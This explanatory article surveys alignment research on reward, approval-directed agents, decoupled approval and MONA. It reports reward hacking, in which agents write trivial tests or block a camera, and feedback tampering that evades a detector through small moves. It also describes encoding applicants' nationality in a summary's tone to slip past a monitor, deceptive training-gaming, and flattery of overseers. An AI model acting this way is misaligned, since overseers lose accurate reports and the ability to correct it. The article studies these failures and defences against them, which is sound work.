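Turner next argues that selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, because the agent scores the same whichever of the three it wants. Similarly, if overseers approved of a review exactly when it was correct, selecting for approval would favour an assistant that wanted to write correct reviews as much as one that wanted approval.

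The reply is that overseers sometimes approve incorrect reviews and reject correct ones. Christiano called a reward perfectly aligned with the task "an extremely strong condition", and thought Turner should have stated that condition if his essay relied on it. When a proud overseer marks down an accurate warning, selection can favor an assistant that wants approval over one that wants to be correct.

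However, the rejoinder shows only that plain honesty will not get the highest score. This is a reason to doubt that training on fallible approval will produce reliably honest agents, but it does not show that the highest scorer wants approval. Fixed rules about whom to flatter can score just as well, as they did on the 100 reviews. Another reader of the essay thought Turner's real point was that many kinds of thinking earn the same reward, so anyone who predicts that an agent will prefer reward to the task needs a further reason.

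Byrnes took a middle position in the comments. He thought Turner should have claimed only that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward. If reward and the task go together in the first examples an agent meets, it might come to want the task, the reward or both, and he found it hard to predict which. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, an essay written in response to Turner's, similarly accepts only that current reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce systems that act to maximize reward. It also doubts that current systems have values in any meaningful sense.

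The same author points out that researchers do want systems that maximize reward. They keep the training methods that earn high scores and discard others, which adds a second round of selection on top of training itself. The author therefore guesses that Dreamer, a general-purpose learning method whose designers pushed hard for high scores, would produce policies more like reward maximizers than a method chosen only to be good enough for an experiment would. One commenter had considered this pressure and concluded it was probably too weak to make policies care about reward.

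Turner's last reason is that an agent with other aims will try to keep them. The trash robot leaves its own button alone because it predicts that pressing it would make it care about the button, and that less trash would then reach the can. Turner thinks something like this explains why most people who care about dogs or friends don't arrange their lives around stimulating the brain's reward system.

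He gave a more detailed example in his reply to Christiano. An agent has learned to collect raspberries, each with a reward of 1. It then faces a maze that contains a blueberry with a reward of 100. If it understands that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries, it can choose never to enter the maze. The policy gradient then can't reinforce eating the blueberry, because the agent never eats it and so never receives the reward.

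A commenter objected that an agent able to foresee the update would also foresee the reward, and that any sensible planner would go for the blueberry. The commenter bet that EfficientZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, would. Another reader defended Turner, arguing that a planner steered by a learned estimate of value can foresee the reward of 100 without wanting it. Turner added that people noticed the pull of vices long before they knew brains had reward circuits.

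Turner's argument requires an agent that understands its own training, already has settled aims and can choose what it tries. A chat assistant has only limited control over what it tries, because the developers choose its prompts and its answers are partly random.

### Guarding an aim by seeking approval

An agent that wants to protect its aims could also do the opposite of what Turner describes and deliberately earn as much reward as possible. Byrnes explained the difference with another raspberry example, in which a person wants lots of raspberries to get eaten. If their own desires might change during their life, they should avoid addictive drugs, which might make them stop caring about raspberries. But if they inherited their love of raspberries, and evolution will determine which genes survive, they should have as many descendants as they can, because the descendants will love raspberries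 too.

Training on ratings partly resembles both cases. It changes the agent as it goes along, as drugs change a person, but only after the agent has finished an answer and someone has scored it. An honest assistant that warns the proud overseer and gets a 4 becomes a little less inclined to give warnings. If it foresees this, it might avoid the correction by praising the overseer's plan, intending to be honest once training is over. Cotra predicted this behaviour for an Alex that wanted to help people. This strategy may not work, since the update after an 8 strengthens whatever produced the praise, including the willingness to deceive.

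*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* illustrates the same possibility with a captive human whom alien scientists train to predict alien text. After each wrong prediction, the aliens operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely next time. When the instructor leaves the answers in view, the captive copies them, perhaps with an occasional deliberate mistake to avoid suspicion, and the aliens conclude that they have trained a brilliant predictor. The captive does not value high scores for their own sake, but pursues them throughout training to escape surgery. A commenter thought the analogy was weak because the captive has aims before training starts and an AI system does not. The author replied that a system about as capable as a human would very possibly be able to cheat at current training processes. That reply addresses whether such a system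 could cheat, but not where it would get the aims it was protecting.

Some researchers thought Turner's main point was not new. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. Such a model's objective may differ from the one its training maximizes. Hubinger commented that the paper is "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to get an agent that actually optimizes for a specified reward. He agreed that many alignment researchers used to make the mistake Turner describes, but thought most serious ones no longer did. Turner thought few had fully absorbed the point, and that some who called it obvious had not.

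Turner goes further than the paper in two respects. He expects that trained agents probably won't strongly optimize any reward signal, and he thinks calling reward an objective is itself a mistake. One of the paper's authors replied that whether to call reward an objective is a matter of terminology.

The same author added that reinforcement of existing computations is "completely core" to the paper's account of deception. In that account, a model that understands its training behaves as the training rewards, and the updates strengthen it because of that understanding. So a person can accept everything Turner writes about how updates work and still expect some agents to manipulate their overseers, seeking approval as a means to something else.

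### A toy calculation

A small invented model shows how much a difference in score can change an agent during training. Suppose an overseer scores each piece of work 1 if they approve of it and 0 if they don't. In each case, the agent either aims at approval or gives honest help. Aiming at approval always gets it, so the average score is 1.00. Honest help gets approval except in the 5% of cases where the overseer errs, so the average is 0.95.

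Let p be the share of cases in which the agent aims at approval. Training adjusts a single number z, called a logit, which can take any value and fixes p through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When z is 0, the two approaches are equally common. The average score J and its gradient are

$$J = 0.95 + 0.05\,p, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dz} = 0.05\,p\,(1-p)$$

The gradient is largest at an even split, at 0.0125, and close to zero when either approach is rare. Suppose z rises at a rate equal to the gradient. A unit of time in this model has no fixed length in real training, so only comparisons between times are meaningful.

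| Share aiming at approval at the start | Gradient at the start | Share after 1,000 time units | Time to reach an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00105 | about 20,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.019 | about 2,160 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.97 | about 266 |

People who find the selection argument convincing can point out that the share rises in every row. The gradient is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the drift occurs however honest the agent is at the start. Honest help becomes steadily less common, even though it is the right response in every case and wins approval in 95% of them. The drift is faster when the overseer errs more often. If the overseer erred in 25% of cases, an agent that started at 0.001 would reach an even split in about 4,050 time units.

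People on Turner's side can point to how often each agent aims at approval after 1,000 time units. The agent that started at a share of 0.1 does so almost all the time, while the agent that started at 0.001 has barely changed. The difference in score is the same for both, so the score alone doesn't predict what a training run of limited length will produce. Aiming at approval raises the score only in cases where the agent does it and the overseer errs. If the agent aims at approval in one case in 1,000, the two coincide in one case in 20,000. Real training learns from a sample of cases, and a sample of 10,000 would more likely than not include none of these.

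The model leaves out several things that could change the result, such as a third way to handle a case. Suppose this is a fixed habit of flattering people who seem proud, and that it also scores 1.00. If each approach has its own logit, and the habit starts at 1% and aiming at approval at 0.1%, both grow at the expense of honest help, but under a policy gradient the more common one grows faster. The flattering habit eventually takes over almost every case, while the share aiming at approval never gets above about 0.6%. If the starting shares are swapped, aiming at approval wins. When two approaches earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common prevails, which is close to what Turner claims. The overseer of the home-cooking plan gets a misleading review in both cases.

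The model also omits the penalty developers usually apply for moving away from the starting model. If that penalty applied to the two original approaches with a strength β of 0.1, the share aiming at approval would rise from 0.1% to about 0.17% and stop there. With β at 0.005, it would rise to about 96%. In the model, an agent aiming at approval also never misjudges its overseer. If such mistakes lost it approval in more than one case in 20, honest help would score higher and the share aiming at approval would fall.

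In a real network, the parameters that produce an approach on one task also affect behavior on other tasks. Many tasks could therefore together strengthen a general habit of predicting ratings, and it could grow faster than it does here. However, an agent that foresaw the effect of updates might hold its own p at zero, as the agent in the reader's story does.

The starting share matters most, and it is an assumption of the model. In 2022 Turner had little reason to put it much above zero, since he thought an agent early in training would not be thinking about reward. But in 2025 he conceded that a language model might already think about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

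## Agents designed to take the action their overseer would approve of

In the disputes so far, a developer trains an agent on ratings and then has to find out what the agent aims at. With Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent, the developer decides in advance that the agent will choose every action by predicted approval, and then has to keep the agent from influencing the person whose approval it predicts. Christiano's 2014 essay on the design also appears on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*.

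### How the agent chooses

The agent estimates the overseer's considered rating of every action open to it, and takes the action with the highest estimate:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\rho(a)]$$

where ρ(a) is the rating that the overseer would give action a after considering it at length, and the expectation allows for the agent's uncertainty about that rating. The easiest version to picture uses a system that can answer questions in plain English. The program asks what the overseer would reply if they understood the situation and had a few hours to decide, on a scale from 0 to 1, how good the action is. It repeats the question for every action and picks the winner.

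An agent like this plays chess only as well as its overseer can judge chess. If the overseer would never understand a brilliant move, the agent estimates that they would give it a low rating and doesn't play it. Christiano accepted that each decision has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, but gave several reasons to want such an agent. The rating is hypothetical, so one person can oversee many agents without rating anything. The imagined overseer can have much more time than a real one, as well as computers, assistants and hindsight. The overseer can also judge very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. If the agent makes billions of these decisions a second and each gets hours of imagined thought, the whole system can be much smarter than the overseer.

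The overseer's ratings have to reflect how much a mistake matters. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while the overseer knows for certain whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent drives. Suppose instead that the overseer still gives a 1 for driving across a safe bridge, but gives −1,000 for driving onto one that collapses and 0.9 for stopping unnecessarily (the last two numbers are invented). Driving then has an expected rating of about −9, and the agent stops.

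### Why Christiano expected it to fail gracefully

Christiano thought small mistakes in specifying the design would have small consequences. If the overseer was apathetic and judged proposed actions superficially, the agent would behave half-heartedly, and people would soon notice unless the overseer had also approved of hiding the problem. A small mistake in an agent's goal is more dangerous, because an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide that goal from anyone who might correct it.

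He applied the same reasoning to other mistakes. If the agent turned out smarter than the overseer expected, the only problem would be that it couldn't use all its intelligence. A simple misunderstanding of what the overseer wanted would leave the agent inert, not malicious, and the overseer could guard against deeper misunderstandings by approving when the agent chose to consult the overseer. An approval-directed agent would also change how it made decisions, or accept a wiser overseer, whenever its current overseer would rate that highly, so an early mistake need not become permanent. One reader objected that a manipulator might persuade the overseer to hand over control.

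The argument works best for careless errors. The overseer of the home-cooking plan is proud rather than careless. If the agent predicted only their first impression and praised the plan, perhaps nobody would notice until the company had lost money on a few thousand boxes. But the agent would still have no motive of its own to hide the courier's quote, and would do so only if it predicted that the overseer would rate hiding it highly.

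### Ratings of this action and ratings still to come

Christiano also considered an agent that has only examples to learn from. At each moment, it predicts the approval each action would get and takes the action with the highest prediction. The overseer may enter a rating at any time, for any action at any earlier moment. A clever agent will eventually work out that "approval" refers to whatever the overseer later enters. AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximizes reward, would also work this out and would then try to influence the entries. Christiano claimed that his agent "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", because it compares predictions for the present action and does not add up later ratings.

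The difference appears if work on the home-cooking plan takes two days. On Monday the overseer asks the assistant to tidy the accounts, and on Tuesday to review the plan. While tidying, the assistant could slip in a note arguing that the best reviewers are encouraging. The overseer finds the note out of place and takes a point off Monday's rating, but on Tuesday the note leads them to rate praise more highly. The ratings are again invented, and the overseer gives them without much reflection.

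| Monday | Tuesday | Monday's rating | Tuesday's rating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidies the accounts | Praises the plan | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Tidies the accounts | Warns about delivery | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Tidies and adds the note | Praises the plan | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Tidies and adds the note | Warns about delivery | 6 | 2 | 8 |

An agent that maximizes its total rating writes the note and then praises the plan, giving up one point on Monday to gain two on Tuesday. An agent that considers only the rating of its present action leaves the note out, because that earns a 7 instead of a 6. An agent that discounts later ratings writes the note only if it values a point on Tuesday at more than half a point on Monday.

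The short-sighted agent still praises the plan on Tuesday, because praise would get an 8 and a warning a 4. The other part of Christiano's rule prevents this by having the agent predict the rating the overseer would give after long consideration, which would be 2 for the praise and 9 for the warning. An approval-directed agent needs to be short-sighted so that it has no reason to prepare the overseer for a later rating, and it needs to use considered ratings so that it has no reason to flatter them now.

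Christiano added the qualification that the agent's predictions depend on what it expects itself to do, since its actions affect what the overseer will later think. Suppose the overseer rates Monday's work that evening, and reading the note would persuade them to give it a 9 instead of a 6, while plain tidying would get a 7 either way. An agent that expects to write the note predicts a 9 for it, so writing it looks best. An agent that expects not to write the note predicts a 6 for it, so leaving it out looks best. Each expectation seems to confirm itself, and the rule alone does not determine which one the agent will have.

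### Actions that the overseer misjudges

Christiano warned that an overseer might rate some actions highly because they didn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing approval might find and take those actions. He proposed making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. The agent would choose what to calculate or look up by asking what the overseer would approve of, rather than what would raise its final rating. An overseer would probably approve of checking each cost in the appendix against the profit figure. They would not approve of trying forty opening sentences to see which one flattered them most, so the agent would never run that search.

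One reader objected that this only moves the overseer's errors down a level. The objection is partly right, since a proud overseer might well approve of skipping the appendix, and an agent that skipped it would miss the delivery cost. But the agent would only be sharing the overseer's mistake, not searching for mistakes to exploit.

An agent can't choose every step by checking whether its overseer would approve. A program moves data because that is its next instruction, and checking for approval first would itself involve moving data. Christiano replied that goal-directed programs have the same problem, and that in both cases simple rules can do the low-level work as long as somebody chose them for the right reason. He still thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent with no goal-directed behavior inside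 it.

In 2014 he also doubted that a black-box search could produce such agents. In this kind of search, developers test many candidate agents and keep the ones that behave best, without much insight into how they work. There is little data on approval. The search also gives developers no control over an agent's internal workings, which would probably be geared toward whatever measure of approval-directedness they used. And an agent that maximized reported approval in tests might not do so elsewhere, just as people do not reliably maximize the number of their descendants. Turner made much the same comparison with evolution in 2022.

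Christiano later withdrew this doubt in a note to the essay. He had come to think that developers probably could build approval-directed agents with powerful black-box search or gradient descent, and he now prioritized either handling that case or understanding exactly what prevented it. This matters because developers train language models by gradient descent. In the note he refers to his later work but gives no argument against his three original reasons.

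Another reader described an extreme case of the danger of misjudged actions, in which the agent has an unlimited computer and a perfect scan of its overseer. The computer describes every possible course of action to a simulated overseer, who turns a dial to show approval, and the agent takes the course with the highest reading. The reader argued that this search would find a sequence of actions that brainwashed the simulated overseer into approving.

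Christiano replied that this happens only if the search covers whole sequences and the overseer rates each sequence as a unit. If the overseer rates single actions, the search can find only single actions that win approval. He added that the harm comes from describing the sequence to the overseer, not from carrying it out. Ideally, the overseer would be smarter than the process that proposes actions. This idea underlies his later scheme of iterated amplification, in which AI systems help a person judge more capable successors. But he conceded that a long enough search will find actions that the overseer misjudges, even if the process proposing them is not very clever. He said that approval of internal decisions was meant to address this.

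His point about descriptions is not very reassuring, because an agent that picks an action for the effect of its description isn't picking it on its merits. His concession matters more, because the risk grows with the size of the search. If one description in a million exploits some weakness in the overseer, a search through 1,000 descriptions has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, and a search through 10 million is almost certain to. The design therefore depends on a limited search, a strong overseer, or an agent that doesn't look for weaknesses. Turner's later criticism is about the last of these.

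### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind turned part of the design into a training algorithm in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They gave the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's reported satisfaction. It might learn to make the user easier to satisfy or more inclined to give high ratings. The algorithm is meant to remove this incentive, even when the agent can influence all of its feedback channels.

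The agent draws an action a from its policy and carries it out. It also draws a second action k, called the query, independently from the same policy. The overseer rates the query, and the update changes the probability of the query:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\tilde d\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)$$

Here, s is the situation and d̃ is the rating as it reaches the agent, which may differ from the rating the overseer gave. Ordinary training on approval is the special case in which k and a are the same action. The overseer's rating is supposed to cover the action's long-term consequences, so the algorithm ignores later ratings.

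Suppose an agent can either work, which the overseer rates 1, or press a button that adds 10 to the next rating, which the overseer rates 0. At first it does each half the time. In ordinary training, working gets a rating of 1 and pressing the button gets 10, so the updates favour the button. Under decoupled approval, the agent presses the button half the time whichever action the overseer is asked about, so every rating is 5 points too high on average. Ratings of work average 6 and ratings of the button average 5. The updates therefore favour work by one point, as they would if the button didn't change ratings.

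Uesato and colleagues proved that this works whenever the corruption adds the same amount to a rating, whatever query the overseer is rating. If δ is the true rating and c the corruption, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\cdot 0$$

The corruption drops out because it depends on the action, which the agent draws independently of the query, and because the direction term averages to zero when the agent draws queries from its own policy.

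Uesato and colleagues tested the algorithm in REALab, a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks stores the number the agent receives as feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can then stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent received ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

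| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of its own actions, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of its own actions, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
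| True rewards, with no blocks in between | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with true rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient therefore removed about as much tampering as anyone could expect.

Much of the improvement comes from ignoring later ratings. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered with the blocks when they came across them on their way to apples, but did not seek the blocks out. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

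The experiment concerns reward tampering more than manipulation, since the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, rather than from a person. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that they assumed accurate approval. They also warned about "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the ratings of queries about those same actions. Monday's note is such an action if it can win the overseer over and so raise its own rating from 6 to 9. If the assistant writes the note with probability p, queries about the note average 6 + 3p, while queries about plain tidying average 7. The updates therefore discourage the note when the assistant writes it less than a third of the time, and encourage it when the assistant writes it more often. Uesato and colleagues suspected that their guarantee might still hold if such actions were rare enough.

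Decoupled approval therefore prevents an agent from benefiting from actions that raise ratings in general, but it doesn't prevent a bad action from winning approval by being persuasive. The overseer has to read a sampled review to rate it, and if its praise convinces them, they will give it an 8 whether or not the assistant ever sends it.

### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepMind paper, applied short-sighted training to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the paper describes Christiano's agents as a similar conceptual target. The method is meant to prevent what the paper calls multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through several undesired steps that would not raise its score separately. The term covers both specification gaming and reward tampering.

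Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it. MONA credits it only with its own reward and a forecast from the overseer:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\quad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

The number γ sets how heavily later rewards count. The immediate reward is r^I, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Developers can cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run a normal policy gradient. The assistant's note on Monday would then get a 6, and the 10 it made possible on Tuesday would never affect the update for Monday's action.

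The agent can still learn to carry out long plans if the overseer approves of each step because of what it makes possible later. Farquhar and colleagues used a diagram of which quantities influence which to prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control the present state and its present rewards, but not later states or rewards. They noted that the agent still has an incentive to convince the overseer that a bad action will turn out well.

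In the first of three experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The code's score was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers told the agent that it was a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

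After about 500 updates, the agent with ordinary training had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested its code only on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. The agent with MONA called Python's sorting function. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. Ordinary training earned higher measured rewards, but MONA's code did better on thorough tests that the agents had not seen.

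In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application, then decided whether to lend based only on its summary. In the invented data, the right answer was always yes for Welsh applicants and no for English ones. Approving applicants whose income exceeded their expenses and rejecting the rest gave the right answer only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality. Correct decisions earned +1 and wrong ones −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

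The agent with ordinary training exceeded that limit without triggering the monitor. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, this agent's performance fell sharply, and its summaries described the same facts more negatively for English applicants. MONA's agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent with ordinary training still hid the information in its tone. They thought the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so the monitor explains little of the result.

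In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole for twice the reward. The MONA agent, which received approval based on a good forecast, pushed in one box. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop doing so. This suggests that MONA removes the reward for cheating and doesn't just make the agent less likely to discover how to cheat.

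### How much depends on the overseer's forecast

Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, asked David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why MONA's agent in the coding experiment did not write trivial tests as well, since a trivial test can be correct and so earn full marks. Lindner thought the model scoring the tests had probably favoured thorough ones a little, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. His group had not tried a scorer that looked only at correctness, and he agreed that with one, nothing in the training would push the agent away from trivial tests. MONA removes the extra reward for preparing to cheat, but it still needs an overseer who at least slightly prefers honest preparation.

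The overseer's forecast can also bring the problem back. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, then used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because its tone swayed the fixed copy. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer rather than on the outcome. Their preferred overseer knows the agent will continue the task and predicts how useful the step will be, without seeing what the agent does next. If the overseer instead played out the whole task and rated the step by the final result, the method would be ordinary reinforcement learning again.

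A human forecast can have the same flaw. Filan raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system writes a book that would turn into propaganda for AI. The overseer reads the first paragraph and approves because they imagine liking the finished book. Lindner accepted that the best possible policy under MONA might still manipulate people in this way, but thought training was much less likely to find it. Filan then described an AI system that makes chemicals and happens to produce one that leaves the overseer slightly woozy and content. If the overseer approves because they expect to enjoy the later products, each update pushes the system a little further in that direction. Lindner said he had no answer to this example.

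Filan worked out that this goes wrong when the overseer foresees that a step will lead to high ratings but not that the agent will get them by manipulation. An overseer who doesn't foresee the ratings gives the step no credit for them, and one who foresees both the ratings and the manipulation rejects it. Lindner thought this failure was unlikely with a single person but possible with a prediction market, where some traders might spot that a step will lead to high ratings and have no reason to ask why. In the business plan example, an overseer who foresaw being delighted on Tuesday might raise the score for Monday's note from 6 to 8, and the short-sighted agent would then write it.

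The other drawback is weaker performance, since an agent that learns only what its overseer finds promising will miss good ideas that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues cited move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They proved that a perfectly trained MONA agent would do at least as well as an expert if its approval were based on that expert's expected results, so it can improve on imitation. But they advised against using MONA on current systems, because its drawbacks would probably outweigh the risks it removes. Lindner told Filan that nobody would build a coding agent the way the experiments did, and that he most wanted future work to provide a realistic demonstration.

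MONA would change little for an ordinary chat assistant. Lindner said that RLHF as developers usually practise it is "kind of MONA already", because it typically optimizes one response at a time. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply needs only one step. Training can also reinforce such replies without any agent searching for them. The schemes matter more for assistants that developers train on whole conversations or long tasks, where the length of a step becomes important. Lindner advised using the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not recover from. If the developer of the business-plan assistant treated Monday and Tuesday as a single step and rated the two days together, training would again reward the note.

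## Whether the shaping view counts against approval-directed agents

On Turner's account, approval only strengthens the habits and motives that earned it, so it seems an overseer could train an AI system with ratings without creating an agent that wants them. But Turner rejects Christiano's approval-directed agents, along with every other design in which the agent aims to have its plans rated highly.

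Turner can consistently accept approval as a training signal and reject it as an aim. In training, the rating changes the agent, which may afterwards care about delivery costs and not about ratings. An approval-directed agent consults predicted approval every time it chooses, so if the design works, it is trying to find the action with the highest predicted approval. Turner's criticism applies to a robot that wants its overseer to judge that it has touched a diamond, but not to an overseer who watches a robot bump around a room and gives it a reward of 1 whenever it touches one.

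The shaping view therefore neither supports nor refutes Christiano's design. A designer could accept everything Turner believes about how training changes an agent and still want an agent that follows predicted approval. Turner makes a separate argument against building such an agent in a second 2022 essay, which advises designers not to align agents to evaluations of plans.

### An actor and a grader

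Many proposals for safe AI pair an actor that proposes plans with a grader that evaluates them. Suppose a designer wants an AI system to make many diamonds. They train a grader to estimate how many diamonds each plan would produce, then train the actor to propose plans with high estimates. If the training goes exactly as intended, the actor cares only about high estimates. Turner calls such an actor a grader-optimizer, an agent whose main aim is a high output from some evaluator of its plans.

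Some plans get a high estimate because they would produce many diamonds, and others because the grader misjudges them. The actor has no reason to prefer those that would produce diamonds. A diamond mine can get only the estimate that its diamonds justify, but a plan that exploits a flaw in the grader might get almost any estimate. A strong enough search for high estimates therefore becomes a search for inputs that fool the grader. Even if the actor never finds one, the designer has spent resources both on a search for weaknesses and on defences against it.

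An actor can exploit a grader without tampering with it. One of Turner's example graders is how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan if he thought about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so the actor can't bribe him, but it can still look for a plan that would have fooled him. Christiano's agent is similarly guided by how highly its overseer would rate an action. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano found it comforting that no other procedure would choose actions the overseer rates more highly. On Turner's argument this is the problem, because an action may get the highest rating by mistake.

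In the home-cooking example, the approval-directed assistant gives the warning, which has a considered rating of 9. But if the assistant could choose among all possible reviews, one might contain a false argument about delivery costs that was persuasive enough for the overseer to still believe it after an afternoon studying the figures, and to rate the review 10.

Turner thinks an AI system that wants high evaluations of its diamond-making has a different kind of aim from one that wants diamonds, not an aim that is almost right. He imagines two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. Both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but the AI system would not. He compares the design to creating a brilliant sociopath who cares only about making toasters, then arranging the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds.

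Ordinary errors in the ratings would not do this much damage. Suppose each plan's rating is its true worth plus a random error, and that worth and error both follow bell curves of the same width. In units of that width, the top-rated of 1,000 plans would have an average rating of about 4.6 and an average worth of about 2.3. For the top-rated of a million, the averages would be about 6.9 and 3.4. The chosen plan would be worth less than its rating on average, but the longer search would still tend to find a better plan. Turner's argument depends on rare plans whose ratings are wildly wrong, and on an actor that will reach them.

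Turner also accepts some limits to his argument. A reader proposed a grader that gives a 1 to the plan of sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and a 0 to every other plan. Turner agreed that an actor can't fool this grader, because the designer has written down the plan. The danger arises when people want a plan that they could not have specified themselves, which is a large part of why anyone would want a very capable AI system. Turner also accepts that a grader might exist in theory that gives its highest score to a plan people would really want, but he doesn't think anyone will find it.

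### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who can choose what her child cares about, after he has been getting into trouble at school. She could make him care extremely strongly about doing things that she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls this version of the boy evaluation-child. She could instead make him value-child, who cares about working hard and behaving well.

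Unlike value-child, evaluation-child has a reason to find out what his mother fails to notice, and to look for behavior that would get a high evaluation from her without any work. He can do this in his head, because he checks his ideas against his own model of her.

Some readers doubted that a mind like value-child's was possible, so Turner described his first day at school in detail. The boy's friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game during mathematics and learn less. He wants to work hard, so he looks for the cause of the problem, identifies the conversation, and leaves to ask another boy about a homework problem. He has made a plan and judged one future to be better than another, but he used that judgement to get himself to work, not to search for the plan he would rate highest.

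So an agent can plan without being a grader-optimizer, which plans in order to get a high evaluation. Turner's example of an ordinary planner is a person who thinks of a few options, judges by gut feeling how good each one is, and takes the best. One commenter, who tries to consider many plans before acting, wondered whether a wide enough search would make them a grader-optimizer. Turner replied that it wouldn't, because they would not strongly want someone to hand them whichever possible plan they would rate highest. They might be curious about that plan, but they wouldn't carry it out just because of its rating, as evaluation-child would want to.

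Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. Another reader suggested that he might learn some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and die after asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed this was possible. He claims only that value-child isn't looking for such mistakes and would want to avoid them, whereas evaluation-child benefits from his mother's mistakes.

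In the terms of the business-plan example, value-child is an approval-shaped agent if his mother's praise taught him to like hard work. Evaluation-child is closer to Christiano's design, because he follows a prediction of her judgement and does not need her to give it. Turner objects that approval-directed agents, if they worked as intended, would be evaluation-children.

### How many actions the agent can choose from

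Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an intelligence at the actor's level, and about 90% confident if the grader was reasonably smarter than the actor. These are judgements that he did not derive from data. They concern graders that must withstand a determined search, so they are less relevant to agents that barely search.

Turner made a concession for approval-directed agents, which rate single actions instead of whole plans. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about a million possible plans, but an agent that rates one action at a time makes only 40 ratings. It is therefore much less likely to come across an option that would fool the overseer. Turner thought that with a small set of actions the problem "should be pretty tame", though the design might have other problems.

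The concession doesn't cover an agent whose single action is a piece of writing. Turner's threshold was a set of actions rich enough to include three-paragraph descriptions. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 10¹²⁹⁰ possible 300-word texts. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest include every persuasive falsehood of that length. Turner expected a smart approval-directed agent to find and exploit such actions, and he contrasted this with Christiano's milder view of an agent that turns out smarter than its overseer expected. The home-cooking assistant's action is a whole review, so it is on the dangerous side of Turner's threshold if it actually searches through possible reviews.

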